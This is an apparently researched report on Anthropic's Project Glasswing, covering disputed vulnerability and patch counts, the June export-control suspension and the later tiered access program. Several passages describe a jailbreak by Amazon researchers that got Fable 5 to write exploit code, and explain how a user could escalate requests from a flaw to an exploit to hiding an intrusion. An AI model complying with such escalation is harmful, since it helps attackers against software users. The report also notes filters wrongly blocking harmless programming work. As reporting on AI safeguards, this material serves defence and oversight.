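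Some of the 530 reported flaws were not among the 1,094 that reviewers confirmed, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a check. Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, 175 of which it counted as high or critical based on the model's own rating. Across all severity levels, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by then, 467 of them vetted. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, put the number fixed at 97 of the 1,596, apparently because it also counted the less serious flaws.

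One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site, for example, would have looked legitimate to visitors.

### Why were there so few patches?

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy gives them before details become public, and it expected many more patches soon. Second, it had probably missed some patches, because 10 of the 75 came without a public advisory and it had to use Claude to look for patches like these. Third, maintainers were overloaded and Mythos Preview was adding to their work. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

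The timing argument was reasonable in May. Anthropic also wrote that severe bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably includes only patched bugs, so it makes maintainers look faster than they were. By autumn the 90 days had run out for every bug reported in spring, and overload was the better explanation.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries and accepted that some were dangerous, but pointed out that almost none had a patch. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand. He called it a big problem that Anthropic refused to release details and asked the public to trust it.

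Coordinated disclosure explains some of the gaps in Anthropic's reporting, but not why Anthropic didn't break down results by partner or show how it rated severity. Members could have filled some of the gaps themselves after Anthropic loosened the confidentiality rules in May.

Schneier did not say what he suspected. The steep drop from findings to patches seems less strange given that Anthropic had reported only about 7% of the candidates to anyone who could fix them.

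### VulnCheck's audits of the ledger

The most persistent outside check came from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Soon after the launch, its researcher Patrick Garrity began counting relevant CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. In the first count, on April 15, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one explicitly mentioned Glasswing. VulnCheck gets publicity from this work, but anyone can compare most of its figures with Anthropic's ledger.

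In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined the ledger in June and found it incomplete. It listed 27 fixed flaws, though Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories in its dashboard announcement. It also left out the one CVE that Anthropic had named at launch. Ten undisclosed findings had already passed the 90-day limit, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month.

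Anthropic did not update the ledger again until about the start of September, so none of the 178 can have appeared there on time. That may not have broken the company's policy, which allows a 14-day extension when maintainers are making progress, lets Anthropic change deadlines in unusual cases, and in one passage suggests a wait of 45 days after a patch. Garrity complained, with some justification, that these rules make it hard to tell what the deadline is.

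Garrity also calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the backlog at its spring pace. In the meantime, other people, including attackers, can find the same flaws.

He repeated the exercise in September and November, each time after Anthropic had added a large batch of entries. The figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

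| Anthropic's open-source findings | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix marked | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |

VulnCheck also gives the November duplicates as 1,670, but only 1,654 makes the entries add up to 7,349.

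In September, Garrity calculated that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed. The arithmetic is correct, but it judges maintainers harshly because it includes more than 23,000 findings that weren't in the ledger and that, as far as the ledger shows, nobody had reported to them. Maintainers had fixed 202, or about 9%, of the 2,298 flaws that they knew about and that Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. By November that share had fallen to about 4%, because the number of reports had more than doubled while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

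Anthropic's ledger may understate the repairs. In September, five months into the project, the company's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched by maintainers, more than twice as many as the ledger. Garrity found that two other lists of advisories on Anthropic's site also did not match the ledger. He suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging to Anthropic than his count of fixes. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside professionals who checked reports before the launch had mostly agreed with Claude's ratings, but the maintainers often did not.

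In May, Claude rated only 27% of all its candidates high or critical, and Anthropic checked and reported the worst ones first, so the 91.5% does not mean that Claude calls nearly everything severe. Maintainers may also give a lower rating for their own reasons, such as knowing that an attacker could never reach the faulty code. The ledger left out the standard measurements behind a severity score, such as whether an attack works over a network and whether it requires a password. Publishing them would have made the disagreement easier to judge.

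The jump in duplicates has at least two possible explanations. Other people may have found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were still queued, as Garrity had warned in September, and 18 of the ledger's flaws already had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may also have been removing cases where its model had reported one flaw twice. The sudden rise between two batch updates is consistent with either explanation.

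Garrity thought the many duplicates and withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of checked findings were real. Duplicates are weak evidence against that claim, because a flaw that someone else found first is still real. Withdrawn findings are a better reason for doubt, particularly as they outnumbered fixes.

### What the audits can't measure

VulnCheck's ledger figures cover only Anthropic's open-source scan, not the fixes that members made to their own code. When Cloudflare repairs a fault on its servers, customers have nothing to install and outsiders usually see no advisory. JPMorganChase has no reason to announce a repair to its internal payment software. Companies that sell software, such as Microsoft and Cisco, publish advisories under their own names but don't have to say which tool found the flaw.

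Poireault's article in Infosecurity Magazine carries the heading that only 217 vulnerabilities were publicly fixed after seven months of Glasswing, but that figure covers only those marked as fixed in one incomplete ledger. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Todd rightly warns that the ledger and the partner survey are different datasets, so we can't compare them directly.

VulnCheck's wider search also shows how much the ledger misses. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by reading advisories, the ledger and changes to the Linux kernel. Garrity argues that Glasswing has achieved little because these made up about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 up to then. That comparison again leaves out members' private repairs, and it counts a flaw in an obscure program the same as one in the Linux kernel.

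### Anthropic sends more reports without checking them

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company said it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings," so in October it started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who sign up. According to Poireault, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk.

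The 6,000 reviews are consistent with the October total of 5,500 verified open-source flaws, since a little over 90% of the checked reports were real. The review count also means that many of the ledger's newer entries had never been checked by a person, so we can infer little about their accuracy from the high accuracy of the reviewed reports.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Curl seems to be such a project, but its experience was poor. Stenberg, its lead developer, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports. VulnCheck's account covers 34 of them. Curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to decide on nine. The May scan had gone similarly, with one vulnerability confirmed from five findings.

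Curl may be an unusually hard test. Many people have searched its code for years, so the model had fewer real flaws left to find there than in a neglected project. But the case does show that when Anthropic skips its own review, someone else has to reject the bad reports, and that is now often an unpaid maintainer.

AI-written patches do not remove this burden. The Hacker News cites work by the password-manager company 1Password and by Veracode showing that such patches can introduce new security problems. Anthropic acknowledged on October 8 in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

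### How many of the flaws did attackers use?

As far as anyone can tell, attackers have exploited very few of the vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. In late September, Garrity found that they had exploited two of 300, or 0.67%. One was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let an attacker slip commands into the site's database. The other was in Rejetto HTTP File Server and let an attacker forge a logged-in session. By November, VulnCheck's list had grown to 442 vulnerabilities, but the number exploited was still two.

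VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but most vulnerabilities are never attacked, whoever finds them. Todd reports that VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026 found that 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws had been exploited, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The low number of attacks also doesn't mean the flaws were trivial, since 180 of the 300 were rated critical or high. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from.

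We would also expect a low count if the project were working, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before an attacker learns of it. But we would see the same count if the flaws had never interested attackers. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what attackers would have found without Glasswing, which a list of published CVEs doesn't show. The list also leaves out any flaw that a member quietly repaired in its own systems.

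## What became of the members' access after the launch?

Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organizations in June. A government order then cut its members off from their newest model for at least two weeks. In October, Anthropic merged the project into its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and placed existing members in the least restricted of three tiers without making them reapply.

### The June expansion

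On June 2, Anthropic extended the project, whose founding members are all American, to about 150 more organizations based in more than 15 countries. Many of the new members were vendors, Anthropic's term for companies and nonprofits whose code many other organizations, including governments, rely on.

Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic did not publish these requirements, but it had good reason to set some after the unauthorized access in April. Every additional member brings more employees, contractors and accounts through which someone could gain unauthorized access.

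The condition also means that the 150 organizations may not have had the model on June 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. But The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* says ENISA had only been invited. Fortune (2026) put the number of firms with access at about 200 in early June, probably by adding the new group to the old one, so fewer may have been using the model.

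Anthropic again did not publish a list of names. Trend Micro announced its membership the next day, so it is one of the most likely members of the June group. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed later in June that it had access to Mythos Preview, but it could have gained that access in April.

Anthropic did not think 200 organizations would be enough. It expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, far too many to vet as it had vetted the first 50, so it planned to expand the CVP as well as Glasswing. The CVP had started as a footnote to the April announcement, where Anthropic promised that security workers could apply for relief if the filters on its next public model blocked their legitimate work.

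### Two versions of a new model

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most security work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to "a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners" for defensive use, as the company later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview but did not replace it immediately. At least two members still had Mythos Preview after June 12. It is unclear whether all 200 organizations received Mythos 5 in the three days before the government intervened, and Anthropic's phrase "small number" suggests that some did not.

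Members who switched to Mythos 5 also accepted a 30-day data retention rule that had not applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same rule for Fable 5 had "real costs for us with customers," but argued that it needed the records to study and stop attempts to get around its safeguards.

### The export-control order of June 12

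At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was using them in an unprecedented way by requiring government approval before foreign nationals could merely use a model.

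The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Glasswing's American members would also have found the order difficult to follow, because large technology companies employ many foreign engineers.

The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. By June 30, Anthropic could report that researchers at Amazon, a founding member of Glasswing and a large investor in Anthropic, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

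Anthropic considered this minor. It tested the same tasks on other models and found that much weaker ones, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration without any bypass. Anthropic's own results are good evidence that this particular jailbreak gave an attacker little help. They don't show whether someone could find a more dangerous one, and Anthropic acknowledged that somebody probably would.

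The jailbreak also does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Members received that model with fewer safeguards, so they had less need to get around them. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gives another reason, officials' concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain a rule about foreign nationals better than the jailbreak does, but the article offers no evidence for it. The government may also have included Mythos 5 because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5.

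### Did members keep Mythos Preview?

Some members kept their access to Mythos Preview after the directive, which named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that its other models were unaffected. Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web.

The order's effect was rather odd, because the public lost Fable 5, which blocks most security requests, while some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model with no such blocks. An order based on what a model can do would presumably have covered Mythos Preview too.

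Other members may have lost the older model. Bloomberg could not establish how Anthropic was deciding who kept it. ENISA learned that it would no longer get any access after the order, only days after a meeting about the arrangement. The directive, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview from a European agency. Perhaps Anthropic had meant to give ENISA the newer model, or did not want to add foreign users while it was negotiating with the government.

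The Next Web points out that the companies known to have kept access were American and the agency that lost its invitation was European, and concludes that the export rule rather than merit determined who kept access. That is plausible, but three cases out of about 200 are too few to establish a pattern.

| Model | June 9 to 12 | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
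| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members | At least some members, including Cisco and Dragos | No announced change | No announced change |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of members | No customers | Approved American organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them | Restored, though the date for some members is unclear |
| Fable 5 | General public | No customers | No customers | General public |

### How access returned

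The government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5. In a June 26 letter obtained by the Washington Examiner, Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions were to get access. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but did not name them. Fatimah (2026) wrote in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies they were.

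Releasing the model with fewer safeguards first made sense because the government could check a list of 100 institutions, while for Fable 5 it had to rely on filters to stop misuse by anyone who signed up. Fortune took the continued block on Fable 5 as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's added limits.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and left the other requirements in effect until further notice. It is unclear from the published parts of the letter whether an approved company could let its foreign employees use the model.

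On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic wrote in a post that day that it had restored Mythos 5 only for the approved American organizations and was still working with the government to extend access to other members in the United States and abroad. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, and Anthropic updated the post that day to say that access to Mythos 5 had been restored as well.

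The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the last members got the model back overnight. More likely, the July 1 update meant that the model was running again, though some members still had to wait for access. Anthropic does not appear to have announced when the wait ended. On August 21 it still said it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the government, so lifting the controls had not fully restored the arrangement that existed in April.

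Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised to work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

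None of these promises bound Glasswing's members directly, but the government could now expect Anthropic to report any serious misuse it noticed at a member organization.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which gave security workers outside Glasswing another reason to want the less restricted version.

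### Members help to rate jailbreaks

The June dispute also gave some members a new role. Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no common scale to settle it. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
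- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things, and low on breadth because it worked only for a narrow kind of request. A jailbreak that let anyone attack many kinds of system with one widely known prompt would score high on all four criteria. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

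The scale would have helped in June only if the government had accepted it. Anthropic invited other developers to join but did not claim that officials had agreed to base their decisions on the scores.

### August: results without direct access

Until August, an organization had to join Glasswing to benefit from a Mythos model's full ability to find flaws. On August 21, Anthropic opened a second route through products that run the model in the background (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

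The first was its own Claude Security, then in public testing for customers on its Enterprise plan. A user chooses a collection of code, and Mythos 5 scans it. For each flaw, the user gets a category, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. The user can't chat with Mythos 5, and works on fixes in Claude Code, which runs only the models the organization already has. A person has to approve every patch.

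Anthropic reasoned that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can keep steering the model. A user with direct access might ask for a flaw, then for an exploit, then for a way to hide the break-in, rephrasing each request until the model complies. A product that accepts only code and returns only a patch doesn't let the user make these follow-up requests. The company that runs the product can also check that the model has stayed within its task.

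This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A patch still shows where the flaw was, which can help an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code. If a dishonest customer managed to get someone else's code scanned, the report would list flaws that an attacker could try to exploit with another tool. The attacker would still have to build the exploit without Mythos 5, which is a considerable obstacle.

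Anthropic also planned to let security companies build Mythos 5 into the products they sell, but in August these products were still "coming soon." Many of its partners already had products based on Claude Opus, a less powerful family of models. The plan would lift a restriction that had kept CrowdStrike from using Mythos Preview in its QuiltWorks service in the spring. It would also let hospitals and utilities without their own security experts benefit from the model through software they already had.

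In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in usage credits for open-source security. The credits are for organizations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or try designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large grants and had not yet named the recipients.

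### The October merger

On October 6, Anthropic combined Glasswing with the CVP. Until then, Glasswing members got Mythos models, while security workers in the CVP got Claude Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, all at a single level of access.

The new program offers three tiers, which all include a Mythos model but differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. Glasswing members' access is therefore less exclusive than it was in April, when they had a model that almost nobody else could use. Since October, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a valid identity document has also been able to apply for Mythos.

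If an electricity company finds a suspicious program on an office computer, for example, its staff can use Defense Access to take the program apart and learn what it does. The company's own testers need Red Team Access to break into the office network as the intruder might have, because that work involves writing exploits. An authorized attack on the systems that control the power grid would require Specialized Access.

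The table follows the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, writing detection rules, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
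| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| User limit | None by default; individual approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Login that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks; keys replaced at least every seven days | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |
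| Review | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently longer because of demand | In depth, together with the US government; no target |

The security controls address the weakness that the April intrusion exposed. An access key is a long password that a program uses to reach the model, and a thief who copies one can use the model until the key expires. Replacing the key every week limits how long a thief can use it. In the setup instructions for its own developer platform, Anthropic requires customers in the two upper tiers to turn such keys off altogether.

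Users in every tier may not use the models for the mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Requests with a stated malicious purpose are also forbidden. The filters on other subjects, such as biology, stay in place for everyone.

### Did existing members have to qualify again?

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that Glasswing members did not need to apply again and would move to Specialized Access without reapproval "for current models." That wording leaves open whether members could face a new review when a later model arrives.

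According to Anthropic's own wording, US officials did not have to approve every Glasswing member in October for the current models, though the government had already approved a list of American organizations in June. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal, could give a different impression. It says that Anthropic and the US government together vet each member of the Specialized tier, and that Glasswing members will move into this tier.

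Members also kept their old terms for the models they were already using, and the new tier applied to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. A member could therefore use an older Mythos model under its private Glasswing contract and Mythos 5.1 under the public rules.

The transfer was generous, because many members would probably have struggled to qualify as new applicants. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight controls and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and that Defense Access suits most organizations that run it. JPMorganChase would have a clear case, but it is less obvious how the Linux Foundation or a phone maker would qualify.

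### What members gained and owed

The main benefit of Specialized Access is that it has the fewest blocks, though it doesn't remove them all. Anthropic warns users in every tier that its filters may still stop some permitted work while it refines them. In April, Anthropic monitored members' security requests to Mythos Preview but didn't block any, so a member moving to a newer model might have more requests blocked than before. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as giving security workers Claude without its filters in exchange for closer surveillance, which is an overstatement because some filters remain.

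The limit of 25 users could be a nuisance for a large company such as Microsoft or Google, which could easily have more than 25 people looking for flaws. Every administrator on Anthropic's developer platform counts towards the limit, and if a company exceeds it, all its workspaces lose their special access until the company is back within the limit. Only people on the team named in the application can join. Anthropic says companies should reserve this tier for the few people whose work Red Team Access still blocks, and give the rest of their security staff a lower tier. It is unclear whether the limit also applies to the older models that members use under their previous terms.

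Members also have to let Anthropic retain their data, so that it can look for misuse. This is a general rule of the program, and it has two exceptions:

- An organization that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use all the program's models for internal work without Anthropic keeping the data.
- Eligible organizations will later be able to store the records in cloud systems they control, through a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is not yet generally available.

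The second exception would reduce the risk posed by a central archive. Until the service is ready, a member without an exemption has to trust Anthropic with descriptions of its unfixed flaws.

By default, the CVP requires that people be able to review requests that the automatic monitoring flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this, so only organizations with an exemption can get new access through Bedrock, even though Amazon is a founding member and Bedrock was one of the four original ways to reach Mythos Preview.

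Anthropic examines every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government," but has not said which agency takes part, what it learns about applicants or whether it can veto them. These questions matter most to foreign organizations, because another country's government helps review their applications. Anthropic wrote in October that it was working with officials to make more organizations eligible, including some abroad.

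Anthropic published some general reasons for turning applicants down. It considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and whether someone could divert the model to another use. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic has not explained how this caution would apply to the National Security Agency, which is itself an intelligence agency and reportedly had Mythos Preview in April.

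### Work for customers

Under the public rules, members may use the model to work for their own customers only if they get a separate approval for each service or product. The April contracts were unpublished, so outsiders could not tell whether they allowed such work. CVP approval alone covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent research into flaws that it reports responsibly. An organization that works for customers without the separate approval can lose its place in the program.

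Anthropic distinguishes these cases by how much direct access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the security company's staff use Claude and give the customer a finished report or repaired code. In a "constrained" product, the customer uses the software directly but can't instruct the model or see its raw answers. Any product that lets customers write their own prompts is "unconstrained," and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for those. The reasoning is the same as in August, but it is now written into the rules for outside companies.

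The distinction matters for founding members such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose business is protecting other companies. Their Specialized Access lets them test their own systems with few restrictions but does not by itself let them sell that ability.

### Changes since October

Two days after the merger, Anthropic announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It offers models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to the people who protect operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as water pumps and power stations. Glasswing's credits could not buy on-site engineers, who can help a utility check and install repairs.

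In November, Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to all three tiers and began using it in Claude Security. Anthropic also sells a faster version to approved organizations at twice the normal price, $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. Both prices are lower than the $25 and $125 it had set for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has also changed how it handles applications. In October it aimed to answer every application within seven business days and assigned each applicant to the highest tier its evidence supported. Applicants now choose a tier and prepare specific evidence for it. For example, an in-house team that wants Red Team Access has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues.

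In October, companies could only register their interest in offering a constrained product. Anthropic now accepts applications for these too, but only for products at the Defense level and only if data retention is switched on.

The next deadline is December 15, 2026. From that date, Defense Access users will need a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, and will no longer be able to use long-lived access keys.

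## Should one company have chosen who got the model first?

In April, Anthropic decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and chose which organizations would get it. Much of the criticism concerns only the second decision. Someone can accept that the model was too dangerous for general release and still think Anthropic should have let defenders apply, published its reasons or left the choice to someone else.

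### The case for the April choice

The main argument for starting with large suppliers is that their repairs reach people who never use the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office with no security staff gets the fix with its next update. If the office had the model instead, it could at most find the flaw and report it to Microsoft. When places are limited, it makes sense to give them to whoever controls the most widely used code.

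A short list is also easier to police. Anthropic didn't block members' security requests, so it depended on vetting, and it could examine 50 organizations much more closely than 5,000. Even so, outsiders reportedly gained access on the first day.

Delay would also have been risky. Alex Stamos told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, and ransomware gangs could then run them without leaving traces for the police. His guess looks reasonable. In hacking tests by the British AI Security Institute, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. But it warned that these results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump.

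In June, the US government ordered work on a public selection procedure, with a deadline of August 1, nearly four months after the launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, defenders would have lost more than half of the six months Stamos expected. That is a strong reason for Anthropic to have chosen the first group itself, but a weaker reason for it to keep control of the choice afterwards.

### One company as gatekeeper

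In June Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers." Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and the AI developers decide who gets it. By June, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the developers earn money from a dangerous model while keeping it away from criminals.

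On launch day, the journalist Kelsey Piper worried that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, quoted her and added that this gave thieves a much better reason to steal the model. But Anthropic would have held the same exploits even if it had shared the model with nobody. Giving the model to the software's suppliers was probably the quickest way to make those exploits useless.

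The best reply to the objection that Anthropic acted as a gatekeeper is that no public authority was ready to choose who got the model first. Anthropic briefed two federal agencies before the launch and offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether officials were taking up the offer. The Defense Department was meanwhile trying to cut the company off. Anthropic could also have kept the model to itself, since no rule required it to share.

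This explains why Anthropic made the choice, but not why it was so private about it. Excluded organizations had one vague public criterion to go on and no announced way to appeal. Anthropic could have published fuller criteria, and the lobbying suggests many organizations would have read them closely.

### Did the coalition restrain competition?

Singh argues that Glasswing risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. One risk comes from the members' promise to share technical information and best practices. The Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can break the law even if nobody fixes prices. The other is that the coalition amounts to a group refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal *per se*, meaning that a court does not weigh its benefits against its harm.

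Singh gives two examples of the advantage members gained. Google could secure products such as its browser before competitors could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike had a model that smaller security companies lacked.

The browser example is weak because Apple and Microsoft, which make Safari and Edge, were also founding members, and Mozilla used the model to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because membership was valuable publicity for a company that sells security. But CrowdStrike could not build Mythos Preview into its QuiltWorks service, so its advantage in the spring was mostly reputation and a head start on securing its own code.

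A claim under Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate parties. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic alone decided who got the model, and a company acting alone generally has more freedom to choose its customers. Singh writes of a collective decision to withhold critical data from outsiders, but offers no evidence that the members made one. The closest thing to such a decision is the confidentiality that partners requested, but each had an obvious security reason to want it, so it is poor evidence of a cartel.

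Singh proposes a modest remedy, a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The review could have set limits on what members exchanged, how long their exclusive access lasted and whether they could use the model to improve the products they sell. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several such letters for companies supplying medicine and protective equipment. A letter doesn't rule out a later lawsuit, but a public authority would have reviewed some of Glasswing's terms, and Anthropic could have asked for one without postponing the launch.

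### Foreign banks, small firms and volunteers

The most prominent complaint from outside the United States came from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. In late May, he told Bloomberg TV that British banks "don't have access to Mythos at the moment" and called this a very important issue, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* (2026). About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's head for the region had said those banks would have the model within a week. A British government institute, however, had already been testing it.

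Bailey added that Mythos was not the only model available, and he was optimistic that the major British banks had others or soon would. OpenAI reportedly gave nine of those banks access to its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber. Japanese banks reportedly joined Glasswing in June, after Japan's finance minister set up a task force on the risks Mythos posed to the financial sector.

Jim Zemlin wanted volunteer maintainers to have equal access, though Daniel Stenberg of curl was fairly content with a report from someone else's scan. Small businesses mostly use software that others write, so they need patches, and people to install them, more than they need the model.

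When a supplier fixes a flaw in software like Windows or Linux, the fix largely protects all these groups too, as long as they install the update. But no American supplier is going to find a flaw in software an organization wrote for itself, such as a British bank's own payment system.

Bailey also said that banks are so interconnected, and the effects of a cyberattack spread so far, that it isn't enough for a country to deal only with its own banks. Anthropic argued that one supplier's repair protects many others. By the same reasoning, one unprotected bank can endanger many others, including American banks that had the model.

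How much the outsiders lost depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models they could already use.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

In a June post, Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims until everyone believed that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, "which is just not true." He gave no evidence there. A reader objected that nobody could make that claim without the data Anthropic was withholding, which is fair, since Schneier himself had complained that the data was missing.

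Epoch AI tested the claim three days later against the public evidence.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Glasswing's launch, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

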